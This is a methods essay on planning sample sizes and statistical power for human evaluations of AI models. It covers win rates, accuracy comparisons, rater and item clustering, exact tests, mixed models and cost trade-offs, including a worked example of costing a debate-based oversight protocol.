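Suppose a company pays reviewers to check whether a model's answers to technical questions are correct. Reviewers currently read each answer with a critique written by a second model. This takes 10 minutes, and they are right 70% of the time. Under a proposed protocol, they would instead read a debate between two copies of the model, which takes 15 minutes. Reviewers earn $60 an hour, so each check would cost $15 instead of $10. The company's records suggest that a wrong judgment costs $100 on average to fix.

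Twenty checks under the new protocol cost an extra $100, so the protocol pays for itself if it prevents at least one wrong judgment in every 20 checks. The smallest gain of interest is therefore 5 percentage points, from 70% to 75% correct.

The cost of a mistake is the least reliable number in this calculation. The threshold would be 10 points if a mistake cost $50 and 2.5 points if it cost $200, so the company should record how it arrived at $100. If a mistake cost $10,000, the threshold would be 0.05 points. No affordable study could detect a difference that small, so the company would have to decide on other grounds.

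The company should also ask whether the money would do more good elsewhere. For example, it could have three reviewers check each answer and take the majority verdict. If their errors were independent, accuracy would rise to 78.4%, but the extra $20 per check would prevent only $8.40 worth of mistakes. Because this option loses money, it gives the company no reason to require more than a 5-point gain from the debate protocol.

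Five points is a more realistic target than the 16-point gain in accuracy in the debates that Carro and colleagues ran. That gain was over people's unaided answers, whereas the company's reviewers already have a critique to read. Dividing 16 by four, as Gelman and colleagues suggest, gives a likely gain of 4 points. A study designed to detect 16 points would need only about a tenth as many judgments as one designed to detect 5, but it would probably find no significant difference. Its interval would also include gains well above 5 points, so the company still wouldn't know whether to adopt the protocol.

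If the true gain is 4 points, even a large study will struggle to distinguish it from 5. But the company would lose little by choosing wrongly, because adopting the protocol would cost only $1 more per check than it saves.

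## Calculating how many judgments are needed

Once a team has chosen the smallest difference it must detect, it can calculate how many judgments it needs. The formulas here treat all judgments as independent, as if each came from a different rater and concerned a different item. Judgments that share raters or items provide less information, so real studies usually need more judgments than the calculated number.

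### The general formula

Suppose a study estimates a difference, such as model A's win rate minus 50%. If a single judgment has variance *V*, the average of *n* judgments has a standard error of √(*V*/*n*). At the usual 5% two-sided threshold, the estimate is significant when it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero.

Over many repetitions, the estimates scatter around the true difference, δ, and 80% of them fall above a point 0.84 standard errors below it. The study has 80% power when that point sits exactly at the significance threshold, which means that δ must equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Solving δ = 2.80 × √(*V*/*n*) for *n* gives the general formula:

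*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *V* / δ² ≈ 7.85 × *V* / δ²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are z-values, distances on the normal curve measured in standard errors. The first depends on the significance threshold and the second on the power. Changing the study design changes only *V*.

### Four common designs

For a win rate tested against 50%, *V* is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so *n* ≈ 1.96/δ². A true win rate of 60% takes 197 judgments to detect, 55% takes 785 and 52% takes 4,906. The variance is slightly smaller when the true rate is not 50%, which lowers the first figure to 194 and barely changes the others. A team that can collect only a fixed number of judgments can solve for δ instead. With 500 judgments, the smallest win rate above 50% it can detect is about 56.3%.

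Close contests between models are common. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two models' answers. Of 34 pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes, six had win rates within 10 points of 50%. Their median distance from 50% was 7.2 points, a difference that takes about 380 judgments to detect. Pairs with a clear winner tended to receive more votes, so close contests may be more common among all pairs than among these 34.

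Lee suggests estimating the lead from a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments and putting it into the formula. Pilots this small are too noisy to estimate an effect, so it is safer to use the smallest effect of interest.

A study that compares two accuracy rates has to estimate both, so *V* is the sum of their variances, *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂), and *n* is the number of judgments in each group. Telling 74% from 84% takes 257 judgments per group, and telling 75% from 80% takes 1,091. The company that wants to know whether debate raises its reviewers' accuracy from 70% to 75% needs 1,248 checks under each protocol. At $10 a check under one protocol and $15 under the other, the study would cost $31,200.

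Telling 50% accuracy in one group from 55% in another takes about 3,100 judgments in total, four times as many as telling a single 55% win rate from 50%. Estimating two accuracies instead of one doubles the variance, so each group needs twice as many judgments, and there are two groups.

For a difference in mean ratings, *V* is twice the square of the ratings' standard deviation. If *d* is the difference in means divided by that standard deviation, each group needs about 15.7/*d*² ratings, or 175 when *d* is 0.3. The t-test, the usual test for means, needs one or two more because it also estimates the standard deviation.

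In a paired study, different people judge the same question under each protocol. A question counts +1 if only the new protocol led to the right answer, −1 if only the old one did, and 0 otherwise. Then *V* = ψ − δ², where ψ is the share of discordant pairs, those in which exactly one of the two judgments is correct. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* gives the range of ψ, which for accuracies of 75% and 80% is 5% to 35%. ψ is 35% when the two judgments in a pair are unrelated. The study needs 150 pairs if ψ is 5%, 621 if it is 20% and 1,091 if it is 35%. An unpaired study also needs 1,091 judgments per group, so pairing helps whenever some questions are harder than others under both protocols.

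A pilot estimates ψ better than it estimates the effect. If 10 of 50 pilot pairs are discordant, a typical chance error in that 20% changes the required number of pairs by less than 30%. The standard analysis is the McNemar test, which ignores the pairs that agree and checks whether the discordant ones split evenly, much like a test of a win rate. *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* explains how to plan such a study with G*Power, a free program.

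The table gives the numbers for all four designs, rounded up.

| What the study must detect | Unit | 80% power | 90% power | 80% power, 0.005 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate of 60% | Judgments | 197 | 263 | 333 |
| Win rate of 55% | Judgments | 785 | 1,051 | 1,332 |
| Win rate of 52% | Judgments | 4,906 | 6,568 | 8,321 |
| Accuracy of 74% or 84% | Judgments per group | 257 | 344 | 436 |
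| Accuracy of 70% or 75% | Judgments per group | 1,248 | 1,671 | 2,117 |
| Accuracy of 75% or 80% | Judgments per group | 1,091 | 1,461 | 1,851 |
| Same, paired, 20% discordant | Pairs | 621 | 831 | 1,052 |
| Mean ratings 0.3 standard deviations apart | Ratings per group | 175 | 234 | 296 |

### What raises the number

Raising power from 80% to 90% halves the chance of missing a real difference but takes 34% more judgments, because the second z-value rises from 0.84 to 1.28. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which tested whether language models favor their own answers when they grade responses to medical questions, planned for 90% power, which required about 114 observations to detect a win rate of 65%.

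A team that discards ties must collect more judgments than the formula gives, because the formula counts only decisive ones. Lee found a median tie rate of 11.4% across the Chatbot Arena pairs, but 21.1% among close pairs. At the higher rate, a team needs 995 judgments to obtain the 785 decisive ones needed to detect a 55% win rate.

Counting each tie as half a win doesn't reduce the number of judgments needed. It shrinks A's overall score from 55% to 53.9%, and the simple formula then gives about 1,260 judgments, which is too many because half-wins also reduce the variance. Correcting the variance gives 995 again. Lee concludes that half-wins make differences harder to detect, but Lee's calculation omits this correction. The treatment of ties matters more for interpreting the result. If 80% of comparisons are ties, a 60% win rate among the rest means that A is ahead by only 4 comparisons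 in every 100, so the smallest effect of interest has to be defined with ties counted the same way as in the analysis.

Making several comparisons in one study raises the chance of a false positive. With five independent comparisons between equal models, the probability of at least one false positive is 23%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the p-value threshold by the number of comparisons. With five comparisons, the threshold falls to 0.01, and each comparison needs 49% more judgments to keep the same power. Comparing every pair among five models makes ten comparisons, which lowers the threshold to 0.005. Detecting a 55% win rate would then take 1,332 judgments per pair, or 13,320 in all. A team can avoid most of these extra judgments by naming one main comparison in advance and treating the others as exploratory.

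*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* proposes the same 0.005 threshold for any novel claim about what AI causes, with exceptions for direct replications and very large preregistered samples. Meeting that threshold takes about 1.7 times as many judgments, in line with the 70% increase given in the Center for Open Science's *we should redefine statistical significance*, which describes an earlier proposal for science in general. If a team adopts the stricter threshold but still collects only 785 judgments, its power to detect a 55% win rate falls from 80% to 50%. Lakens, Adolfi and colleagues (2018) replied to the earlier proposal in *Justify your alpha*, arguing that researchers should justify the threshold they choose. Their approach suits trials of dangerous capabilities better, because a false negative in those trials does more harm than a false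 positive.

### Subgroups and interactions

A team may want to know whether a protocol helps each of two groups, such as novices and experts. To have 80% power within each group, it needs a full sample for each, which doubles the total number of judgments. It needs even more to show that the protocol helps one group more than the other, a difference statisticians call an interaction.

Andrew Gelman explains the arithmetic in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). Suppose half the judges are novices and half are experts, and half of each group uses the new protocol. The protocol's average effect is the difference between two halves of the sample. The interaction is the difference between the protocol's effects on novices and on experts, so estimating it involves four quarters of the sample, which doubles the standard error. If the interaction is also half as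 large as the average effect, its ratio to its standard error is a quarter as large, and the sample must be 4² = 16 times as large to detect it with the same power.

Take a protocol that raises accuracy from 74% to 84% on average. Detecting this gain takes about 510 judgments in total. How many it takes to detect the interaction depends on how the gain divides between the groups:

| Gain for novices | Gain for experts | Interaction | Judgments to detect the interaction |
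|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 points | 7.5 points | 5 points | about 8,200 |
| 15 points | 5 points | 10 points | about 2,050 |
| 20 points | 0 points | 20 points | about 510 |

The rule in *Principles and Guidelines* that interactions need about four times the sample applies only to the second row. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* gives separate recommendations for 12 kinds of interaction, because an interaction's typical size depends on its shape.

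In the first row, a study with 80% power for the average gain has only 10% power for the interaction, so non-significant interactions from studies of ordinary size are almost always inconclusive nulls. Significant interactions are also unreliable, because at 10% power they overstate the true interaction more than threefold on average.

Researchers often don't test the interaction. They find a significant effect in one group but not in the other, and conclude that the groups differ. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, calls this bad reasoning and suggests that it helps explain why so many underpowered interaction studies appear to succeed. If a protocol helps novices by 10 points and experts by 8, chance can easily make only the effect on novices significant.

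### Noise that better measurement cannot remove

Judgments vary because items differ from one another and because repeated measurements of the same item give different scores. Measuring each item more times reduces only the second source of variance.

Miller's formula for comparing two models on an automatically scored benchmark separates the two sources. If both models answer every question *K* times, the required number of questions is:

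*n* = 7.85 × (ω² + (σA² + σB²)/*K*) / δ²

Here ω² measures how much the gap between the models' expected scores varies from question to question. The terms σA² and σB² measure how much each model's score varies when it answers the same question again. Sampling more answers per question reduces the contribution of these two terms but not that of ω².

In Miller's examples, ω² is 1/9 and, when answers vary, σA² and σB² are both 1/6. Detecting a 3-point difference then takes 3,876 questions with one answer from each model per question, or 1,260 with ten. Even with unlimited answers, the team would need 969 questions. Miller derives 1/9 by assuming that both models' expected scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 with a correlation of 0.5. But those assumptions give 1/12, which lowers the minimum to 727 questions.

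Scoring ten answers per question takes little effort when a computer does it. If people had to score every answer, the design with 1,260 questions and ten answers each would take 25,200 judgments, compared with 7,752 for one answer to each of 3,876 questions. Miller also warns against making a model's answers less random to reduce noise. This changes the model's behavior, and it can turn variation between answers to the same question into variation between questions. Resampling reduces only the first kind.

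Wei and Jia made a similar split for human ratings of translations. On a scale from 0 to 100, ratings from 2019 had a standard deviation of 28.81. By comparing repeated ratings of the same translation, they estimated that the raters' own inconsistency had a standard deviation of 21.42 and that real differences in quality between translations had one of 19.27 (the squares of these two figures add up to the square of 28.81). They then imagined a perfect rater who gives each translation the average score that endless human ratings would produce. This rater's scores would be consistent, but they would still vary because every system produces some good translations and some bad ones.

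| True difference between two systems | Ratings per system, ordinary raters | Ratings per system, perfect rater |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 522 | 234 |
| 3 points | 1,448 | 648 |
| 1 point | 13,030 | 5,830 |

These figures are for 80% power. Wei and Jia used 95%, which raises the number of judgments needed to detect a 1-point difference with perfect raters to nearly 10,000. Differences this small matter in practice, since the top five Chinese-to-English systems in a 2019 competition were all within 3 points of one another. Perfect raters would reduce the number of judgments needed here by more than half, but the reduction would be much smaller for a set of expert ratings of summaries in which inconsistency made up only a sixth of the variance.

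The calculation assumes that the two systems' scores are unrelated. If both systems translate the same sentences, a paired analysis cancels the variation caused by some sentences being harder than others, so fewer judgments from the perfect rater could be enough. Wei and Jia also found that BERTScore, an automatic score that compares a translation with a reference version, identified the better system as accurately as about 600 human ratings per system. Its remaining errors are mostly bias, which scoring more translations would not correct.

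### Where the normal approximation fails

All these formulas assume that estimates follow a normal curve. That works well for large samples and for rates near 50%, but it can fail badly when an outcome is rare or nearly certain. If 2 of 40 people complete a dangerous task with a model's help, the usual formula gives a 95% interval from −1.8% to 11.8%, although no rate can be negative. If none of 20 people complete the task, the formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, although 20 failures don't prove that the task is impossible.

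Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the usual interval on simulated evaluations with known true accuracies. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal curve.) With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and coverage was lower still in smaller samples. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed data, also failed in small samples. The simulated accuracies ranged evenly from 0% to 100%, so they included many extreme rates. For a rate near the middle, such as 54 wins in 100, the choice of method barely matters.

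Bowyer and colleagues compare three better intervals for a single rate:

| Method | How it works | 2 successes in 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson | Keeps every rate that a normal test would not reject, recalculating the standard error for each | 1.4% to 16.5% |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | Does the same with exact coin-toss probabilities | 0.6% to 16.9% |
| Bayesian | Treats all rates as equally likely beforehand, then updates on the data | 1.5% to 16.5% |

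They recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval because the exact one is usually wider than necessary. For 0 successes in 20, the exact interval runs from 0% to 16.8%, so even if nobody in a safety test this small succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about one in six. To compare two groups, a team can draw a few thousand pairs of plausible rates, one from each group's Bayesian result, and subtract one rate from the other in each pair. The middle 95% of these differences is the interval for the difference between the groups.

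Exact tests also raise the number of judgments a study needs. With the exact coin-toss test, 194 judgments give about 76% power to detect a 60% win rate, and reaching 80% power takes 200 to 210. The formula gives 432 people per group for distinguishing a 5% completion rate from a 10% rate, but Fisher's exact test, a common choice for rare outcomes, needs about 470.

In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) found that the mid-*p* version of the McNemar test is a good compromise for paired outcomes. It counts only half the probability of the observed result when calculating the p-value. Its false positive rate stayed below 5% in all 9,595 scenarios they examined, yet it was nearly as powerful as the normal approximation. To detect a 25-point difference with 80% power, it needed 43 pairs on average, compared with 49 for the exact test. A team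 should choose its test before it sees the data, because the choice can determine whether a result is significant. In a study of 161 cancer patients, for example, 16 had a complete response only after an additional treatment and 6 only before it. The exact test gives a p-value of 0.053 for these data, and the mid-*p* test gives 0.035.

When no formula fits a design, a team can estimate power by simulation, as Card and colleagues did in their audit. MRC CBU's *Is it really difficult to detect interactions?* provides sample code. For a rare outcome, the team would choose two completion rates, repeatedly draw the number of successes in each group, and count how often its planned test gives a significant result. If power is too low, the team increases the sample size and runs the simulation again. With 200 simulated studies, an estimate of 80% power has a standard error of almost 3 percentage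 points, while 10,000 studies reduce it to 0.4.

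## Dividing the judgments between raters and items

Few evaluations collect the independent judgments that the formulas so far assume. Recruiting and training raters is expensive, so most teams ask each rater for many judgments, and several raters often judge the same item. Judgments that share a rater or an item tend to be similar, which statisticians call clustering. Two studies with the same number of judgments can therefore differ greatly in power, depending on how they divide those judgments between raters and items.

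### The design effect

Suppose three raters judge each of 100 items, and each judgment is a choice between model A and model B. If A's answer on an item is unusually good, all three raters will tend to prefer it, so one rater's choice partly predicts the other two. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the correlation between two judgments of the same item. It is 0 if the judgments are unrelated and 1 if the raters always agree. When two models are evenly matched, an ICC of 0.3 means two raters agree on 65% of items, compared with 50% by chance.

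The design effect is the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of an average. If each item receives *m* judgments:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC

The design effect formula comes from the variance of the sum of one item's *m* judgments. This variance is the sum of *m* individual variances and *m*(*m* − 1) covariances, and each covariance equals the ICC times the variance of a single judgment. If the judgments were independent, the covariances would be zero and the total would be just the *m* variances. The design effect is the ratio of the actual total to this independent total.

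With three judgments per item and an ICC of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.6. The 300 judgments are therefore equivalent to 300/1.6, or about 188, independent ones, and the smallest lead over 50% that the study can detect with 80% power rises from 8.1 to 10.2 points. Adding raters to the same items helps less and less. Ten raters per item would give 1,000 judgments, equivalent to about 270 independent ones, and even an unlimited number of raters would be equivalent to only about 333.

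The same formula applies to judgments that share a rater. In the example of 54 wins to 46, suppose ten people had each judged ten prompts, with a correlation of 0.1 between judgments by the same person. The design effect would be 1.9, so the 100 judgments would provide about as much information as 53 independent ones, and the 95% interval would widen from 44–64% to about 41–67%.

Even a small correlation between judgments from the same rater can greatly reduce the effective sample size when each rater judges many items. If three raters judge 100 items each and this correlation is 0.05, the design effect is 5.95, so the 300 judgments provide about as much information as 50 independent ones.

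### Raters and items as two samples

The design effect handles one kind of clustering at a time, but most evaluations have clustering by both rater and item. In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Clark criticized language researchers for treating their participants as a sample from a larger population but analyzing their words or sentences as if no others existed. Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008) make the same point, noting that there are far too many possible sentences for any study to use more than a sample. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson found in simulations that ignoring one of the two samples can raise the false positive rate to at least ten times the intended level in extreme cases. Similarly, a team that shows 20 prompts to 500 raters learns a lot about those prompts but much less about which model is better in general.

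Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, show how to account for both samples in 15 different designs. In the simplest, *R* raters each judge the same *I* items under both conditions, or compare two models' outputs directly. The variance of the estimated difference then has three parts:

variance = σ²(rater)/*R* + σ²(item)/*I* + σ²(rest)/(*R* × *I*)

Here σ(rater) is the standard deviation, across raters, of the true difference between conditions. It is large if some people like A's style much more than others do. σ(item) is the same measure across items, and σ(rest) covers everything else, including a particular rater's reaction to a particular item. A rater's general harshness affects both conditions equally, so it cancels out and does not appear in the formula. If each rater sees only one condition, harshness doesn't cancel and adds to the rater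 part.

For a win rate near 50%, a single judgment has a standard deviation of 50 points and a variance of 2,500. If raters' personal win rates for A have a standard deviation of 5 points, most raters fall between 45% and 65% when the average is 55%. These differences between raters contribute a variance of 25, or 1% of the total. If items contribute 30%, or 750, the remaining variance is 1,725. When three raters all judge the same 100 items, the variance of the win rate is 25/3 + 750/100 + 1,725/300, or about 21.6, and the standard error is 4.6 points. Differences between raters make up 39% of the variance of the win rate, despite making up only 1% for a single judgment. The 300 judgments give the same precision as 116 independent ones, compared with 188 if the design effect is calculated for items alone.

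Adding items shrinks the second and third parts of the formula but not the first, so the number of raters limits how small an effect a study can detect. With five raters, the standard error cannot fall below 5/√5, or 2.24 points. The minimum detectable effect is therefore at least 6.3 points (2.80 × 2.24), however many items the raters judge. Differences among raters also kept the minimum detectable effect near 0.18 in Card and colleagues' simulations.

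Even 6.3 points is too optimistic, because the team must use the same five people to estimate how much raters differ. The t-distribution accounts for this uncertainty. With five raters, it raises the significance threshold from 1.96 to 2.78 standard errors and the multiplier for 80% power from 2.80 to about 3.77, which raises the floor to 8.4 points. At least one published oversight experiment had only five judges.

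The next table gives the floor for other numbers of raters. The last column gives the total judgments needed to detect a 55% win rate if each item is judged once and the raters share the work equally.

| Raters | Floor, normal formula | Floor, small-sample correction | Judgments needed to detect 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.1 points | 16.3 points | impossible |
| 5 | 6.3 points | 8.4 points | impossible |
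| 10 | 4.4 points | 5.0 points | more than 100,000 |
| 20 | 3.1 points | 3.3 points | about 1,530 |
| 30 | 2.6 points | 2.6 points | about 1,160 |
| 50 | 2.0 points | 2.0 points | about 970 |
| 100 | 1.4 points | 1.4 points | about 860 |

The study would need 785 judgments if each came from a different person. With 30 raters, it would need about 50% more, which is still practical, but with ten raters the study is not practical.

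These figures assume that the standard deviation between raters is 5 points, which is hard to estimate accurately from a small pilot. If a pilot with five raters gives an estimate of 5 points, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 3 to 14. Data from an earlier evaluation with many raters are more useful, if the researchers recorded who gave each judgment.

The number of items also limits power. Judd and colleagues consider an experiment in which every participant judges all the items, each item belongs to only one condition, and the conditions differ by half a standard deviation. If differences between items make up 30% of the variance, their formula gives a maximum power of about 70% with 32 items and 19% with eight, even with unlimited participants.

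### One judgment per item, or several?

With a fixed number of judgments, a team can collect several per item or spread them over more items. The following results show how dividing 300 judgments affects the comparison under the assumptions of the win-rate example.

| How the team spends 300 judgments | Standard error | Equivalent independent judgments | Smallest detectable lead |
|---|---|---|---|
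| 3 raters, who all judge the same 100 items | 4.6 points | 116 | 13.0 points |
| 30 raters, 100 items, three judgments per item | 3.8 points | 178 | 10.5 points |
| 10 raters, 300 items, one judgment per item | 3.3 points | 233 | 9.2 points |
| 30 raters, 300 items, one judgment per item | 3.0 points | 275 | 8.4 points |

The last column uses the normal approximation. Small-sample corrections raise the first figure to about 17 points and the others by at most about 1 point. With 30 raters, moving from three judgments per item to one helps as much as collecting 55% more judgments.

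Simulations based on real ratings support this advice. In *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, Steen and Markert (2021) asked 60 people to judge the coherence and repetitiveness of summaries of 100 news articles, then used a statistical model of the ratings to simulate studies with other designs. One set of simulations compared equally good systems using a standard test that treats judgments as independent. When three raters judged every summary, the test found a significant difference in about 40% of studies, instead of the intended 5%. This implies that the true standard error was about 2.3 times the one the test assumed. Even with 60 raters, the false positive rate was about 3 percentage points too high.

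Steen and Markert then simulated real differences and used tests that account for raters. For the same number of judgments, power dropped sharply when there were few raters. Giving each rater a separate set of articles always gave more power than having several raters judge the same ones, especially when there were few judgments. The simulated differences came from the same data as the model, so the power figures are probably too high, but the comparison between designs is still informative.

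Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, reached the same conclusion for machine translation. Professional translators marked errors in the output of 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese systems, with three translators for every document. The researchers drew smaller studies from these data and measured how often all the significant differences in one study went in the same direction in a repeat. For the same number of ratings, rating each document once gave more stable results than rating half as many documents twice. They also recommend giving raters equal workloads and having the same rater judge every system's output for a given document.

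Low agreement between raters on individual items is not by itself a reason to use more than one rater per item, because much of the disagreement averages out over many items. In the translation data, two raters' rankings of the systems on a single document had a rank correlation of only 0.40 for German and 0.29 for Chinese, but over all the documents that both had rated, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.85. Steen and Markert also found low agreement on individual summaries, yet when they split their data into halves with no raters or articles in common, the systems' average scores in the two halves correlated at 0.91 to 0.98.

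Spreading judgments over more raters has its own cost, since each new person needs recruiting and instruction. If a rater costs *c*(rater) to recruit and train and *c*(judgment) for each judgment, and each item receives one judgment, the cheapest workload is:

judgments per rater = √(*c*(rater)/*c*(judgment) × σ²(within)/σ²(rater))

Here σ²(within) is the variance of one rater's judgments. In the win-rate example, σ²(within) is 2,475 and σ²(rater) is 25. If each rater costs $20 and each judgment $1, the best workload is about 45 judgments per rater. Detecting a 55% win rate would cost about $1,930 with 20 raters, $1,760 with 30 and $2,860 with 100. The cost varies little near the minimum, so rough estimates of the variances are enough to choose a workload.

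Some studies cannot find enough items to collect only one judgment on each. If 30 people give 15 responses each, giving everyone different items takes 450 items, while giving everyone the same ones takes only 15. An oversight experiment may need difficult questions with answers that experts have checked, and researchers may not be able to find 450 of them. Judd and colleagues suggest a compromise, which is to split the people into groups and give each group its own set of items. Three groups of ten people with 15 items per group would use 45 items, three times as many as if everyone shared one set, and each person would still give 15 responses.

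Giving each participant a different random sample of items also allows a simpler analysis. R-bloggers' *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy* describes this remedy, which Clark proposed. Each participant's average then includes the variation between items, so an ordinary test on those averages is valid. This works only if the team plans the assignment, because on a crowdsourcing site where people can judge as many items as they like, a few raters may supply most of the data.

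*Power, Dominance, and Constraint*, which compares research traditions in psychology, likewise finds that adding people increases power more than adding trials per person. The size of the advantage depends on how much the effect varies between people. Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, analyzed reaction times from 1,020 people who each responded to 420 words. The people's average speeds had a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds, but the effect under study varied much less between people, and the residual variation of a single response was about 149 milliseconds. In data like these, power depends mostly on the total number of responses, and extra trials are nearly as useful as extra people. They recommend at least 1,600 responses per condition, such as 40 people responding to 40 words each, but this figure applies to reaction times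 and should not be carried over to win rates.

### Why some metrics need many ratings per item

Other recent studies recommend as many as 100 ratings per item rather than one, mainly because they measure something different. A win rate or an average rating is an average over all judgments, so errors in judgments of different items can cancel out. Some evaluations instead test how well a model predicts people's opinions, such as how toxic they find a comment. These evaluations treat the average human rating of each comment as the correct answer, and that average is unreliable when each comment has few ratings.

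Suppose the true average rating of every comment is 3.0 and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1. Models are scored by mean absolute error, the average distance between a model's prediction and the human average. Model A always predicts 3.0 and model B always predicts 3.3, so A is better by 0.3 points when measured against the true averages. If each comment has only one rating, the gap shrinks to 0.04, with an average error of about 0.80 for A and 0.83 for B. With ten ratings per comment the gap is 0.11, and with 100 it is 0.22. Adding more comments with one rating each would measure the 0.04 gap more precisely but would not make it larger.

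Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, studied this tradeoff with simulations fitted to seven data sets of human ratings. They compared an ideal model, whose responses followed the same distribution as people's, with a slightly distorted copy. When the total number of responses was fixed, collecting more per item made the difference in mean absolute error easier to detect. Even with 1,000 items, the difference in this metric was significant only with at least 25 ratings per item.

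They found the opposite for a metric that counts the items on which one model comes closer than the other to the human average. A small change in the human average often doesn't change which model is closer, so extra ratings on an item add little, and it is better to rate more items. This count resembles a win rate, except that no person compares the two models directly.

The simulations treated responses to different items as independent, as if each rater judged only one item. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) dropped that assumption by using data that identify each rater. In one data set, DICES, all 123 raters judged the safety of the same 350 conversations. In another, people rated the toxicity of social media comments in batches of 20. The researchers resampled the data to create many artificial studies,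 either picking ratings separately for each item or keeping track of raters across items. In each study, they compared a model that matched the human responses with one in which they had randomly changed a share of the responses.

Tracking raters made significant results harder to obtain. The next table gives the smallest tested budget that produced a significant difference when the researchers changed 30% of the responses, and the best number of ratings per item at that budget.

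| Data and metric | Ignoring who gave each rating | Tracking raters |
|---|---|---|
| DICES, mean absolute error | 1,000 ratings, 40 per item | 1,000 ratings, 100 per item |
| DICES, accuracy | 5,000 ratings, 40 per item | 5,000 ratings, 40 per item |
| Toxicity, mean absolute error | 500 ratings, 9 per item | 1,000 ratings, 20 per item |
| Toxicity, accuracy | 500 ratings, 1 per item | 2,500 ratings, 1 per item |

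(Accuracy here is the share of items on which a model's most common response matches the human majority.)

The rise from 40 to 100 ratings per item is large but uncertain. Pandita and colleagues tried no more than 100, so the best number may be higher. When they changed only 20% of the responses, the best number rose less, from 80 to 100 on DICES and from 8 to 10 on the toxicity data. The budgets they tested were also widely spaced, so smaller differences in the budget needed would not be visible.

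A further explanation for the DICES result is that, when the researchers tracked raters, every chosen rater judged every chosen item. The number of ratings per item therefore equaled the number of raters, so adding raters meant collecting more ratings per item. A team that can assign different raters to different items can add raters without adding ratings per item. It should normally do this to estimate a win rate, an accuracy rate or an average score, and keep repeated ratings for questions about what people think of each item.

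### Estimating power by simulation

Simulation is useful for clustered judgments as well as for rare outcomes, especially when raters do unequal amounts of work or the analysis is complicated. *Power Analyses*, a set of workshop notes, divides the work into creating the design, generating data, fitting the model and repeating. For a comparison of two models, the procedure might look like this:

1. Decide who judges what. For example, 30 raters each judge ten different items, which makes 300 judgments.
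2. Choose the smallest effect of interest and the variation between raters and between items. For yes-or-no outcomes, these values should be in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, because adding numbers on this scale can never produce a probability below 0% or above 100%.
3. Generate a data set. Draw a personal preference for each rater from a normal curve with standard deviation 0.28, and a lean toward A or B for each item from one with standard deviation 1.6. Add both to an overall advantage of 0.28 for A, convert the sum to a probability and toss a coin with that probability. These values roughly reproduce the earlier example, with an average win rate of 55%, raters who differ by about 5 points and an ICC for items of about 0.3.
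4. Fit the planned analysis to the data and record whether the result is significant.
5. Repeat the last two steps at least 1,000 times. The share of significant results is the estimated power.

With these values, power should be a little under 40%. According to the variance formula, a study with 30 raters reaches 80% power when each rater judges about 39 items.

The usual analysis is a mixed model, which estimates the overall difference between conditions along with how much raters and items vary. For ratings, Howcroft and Rieser give a formula in the notation of the statistics program R:

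`rating ~ system + (system|participant) + (system|item)`

The first term is the average difference between systems. The second allows raters to differ in harshness and in which system they prefer, and the third does the same for items. Leaving out the differences in preference is a serious mistake, because they make up the rater part of the variance and limit how small a difference the study can detect. If only one rater judges each item, the model cannot separate every kind of variation, and Steen and Markert dropped the item terms for such designs. When a complicated model fails to produce stable estimates, as sometimes happens, Judd and colleagues suggest removing interactions that are probably close to zero.

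The team should also run the simulation with no true difference between the models. About 5% of the results should be significant. If the figure is much higher, the analysis is ignoring some of the clustering and its power estimates can't be trusted. This happened in Steen and Markert's simulations with three raters.

The variances are the least certain inputs. Brysbaert and Stevens drew random groups of people and words from their large data set instead of inventing variances. With 40 people and 40 words in total, the average power to detect a 16-millisecond effect was only 41%. They also tried an online calculator based on an earlier version of Judd and colleagues' formulas and found it too optimistic for these data. Its results depended heavily on some small variances that are hard to estimate. A team without a large data set should repeat its simulation with low, middling and high values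 for the variation between raters, and plan for the high value if possible.

### Treating ratings as ordered categories

For ratings on a scale, the choice of statistical model also affects power. A linear mixed model treats the points on the scale as equally spaced. An ordinal mixed model assumes that each rater has an underlying, continuous impression of quality, and that cutoffs divide these impressions into the points of the scale. The model estimates the cutoffs from the data, so the steps can be unequal.

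For example, suppose impressions of one system follow a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and raters give the top score to anything above 1.5. About 7% of ratings will be top scores. If a better system raises the average impression by 0.5, that share rises to 16%. The same improvement changes the shares of the other scores by different amounts. The ordinal model uses all of these changes, while the linear model uses only the change in the average score.

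Howcroft and Rieser fitted ordinal models to real ratings of generated text and used the results to simulate experiments with 50, 100 or 500 items and three or ten ratings per item. Each simulated participant rated 25 items. The ordinal model was more likely than the linear model to detect the true difference at every effect size, and with 50 items it had about as much power as the linear model with 100. Ordinal models help most when differences are small, and small differences are common. Nine of the 12 differences that Howcroft and Rieser estimated between real systems were less than about three-quarters of the average distance between the cutoffs that separate one rating from the next.

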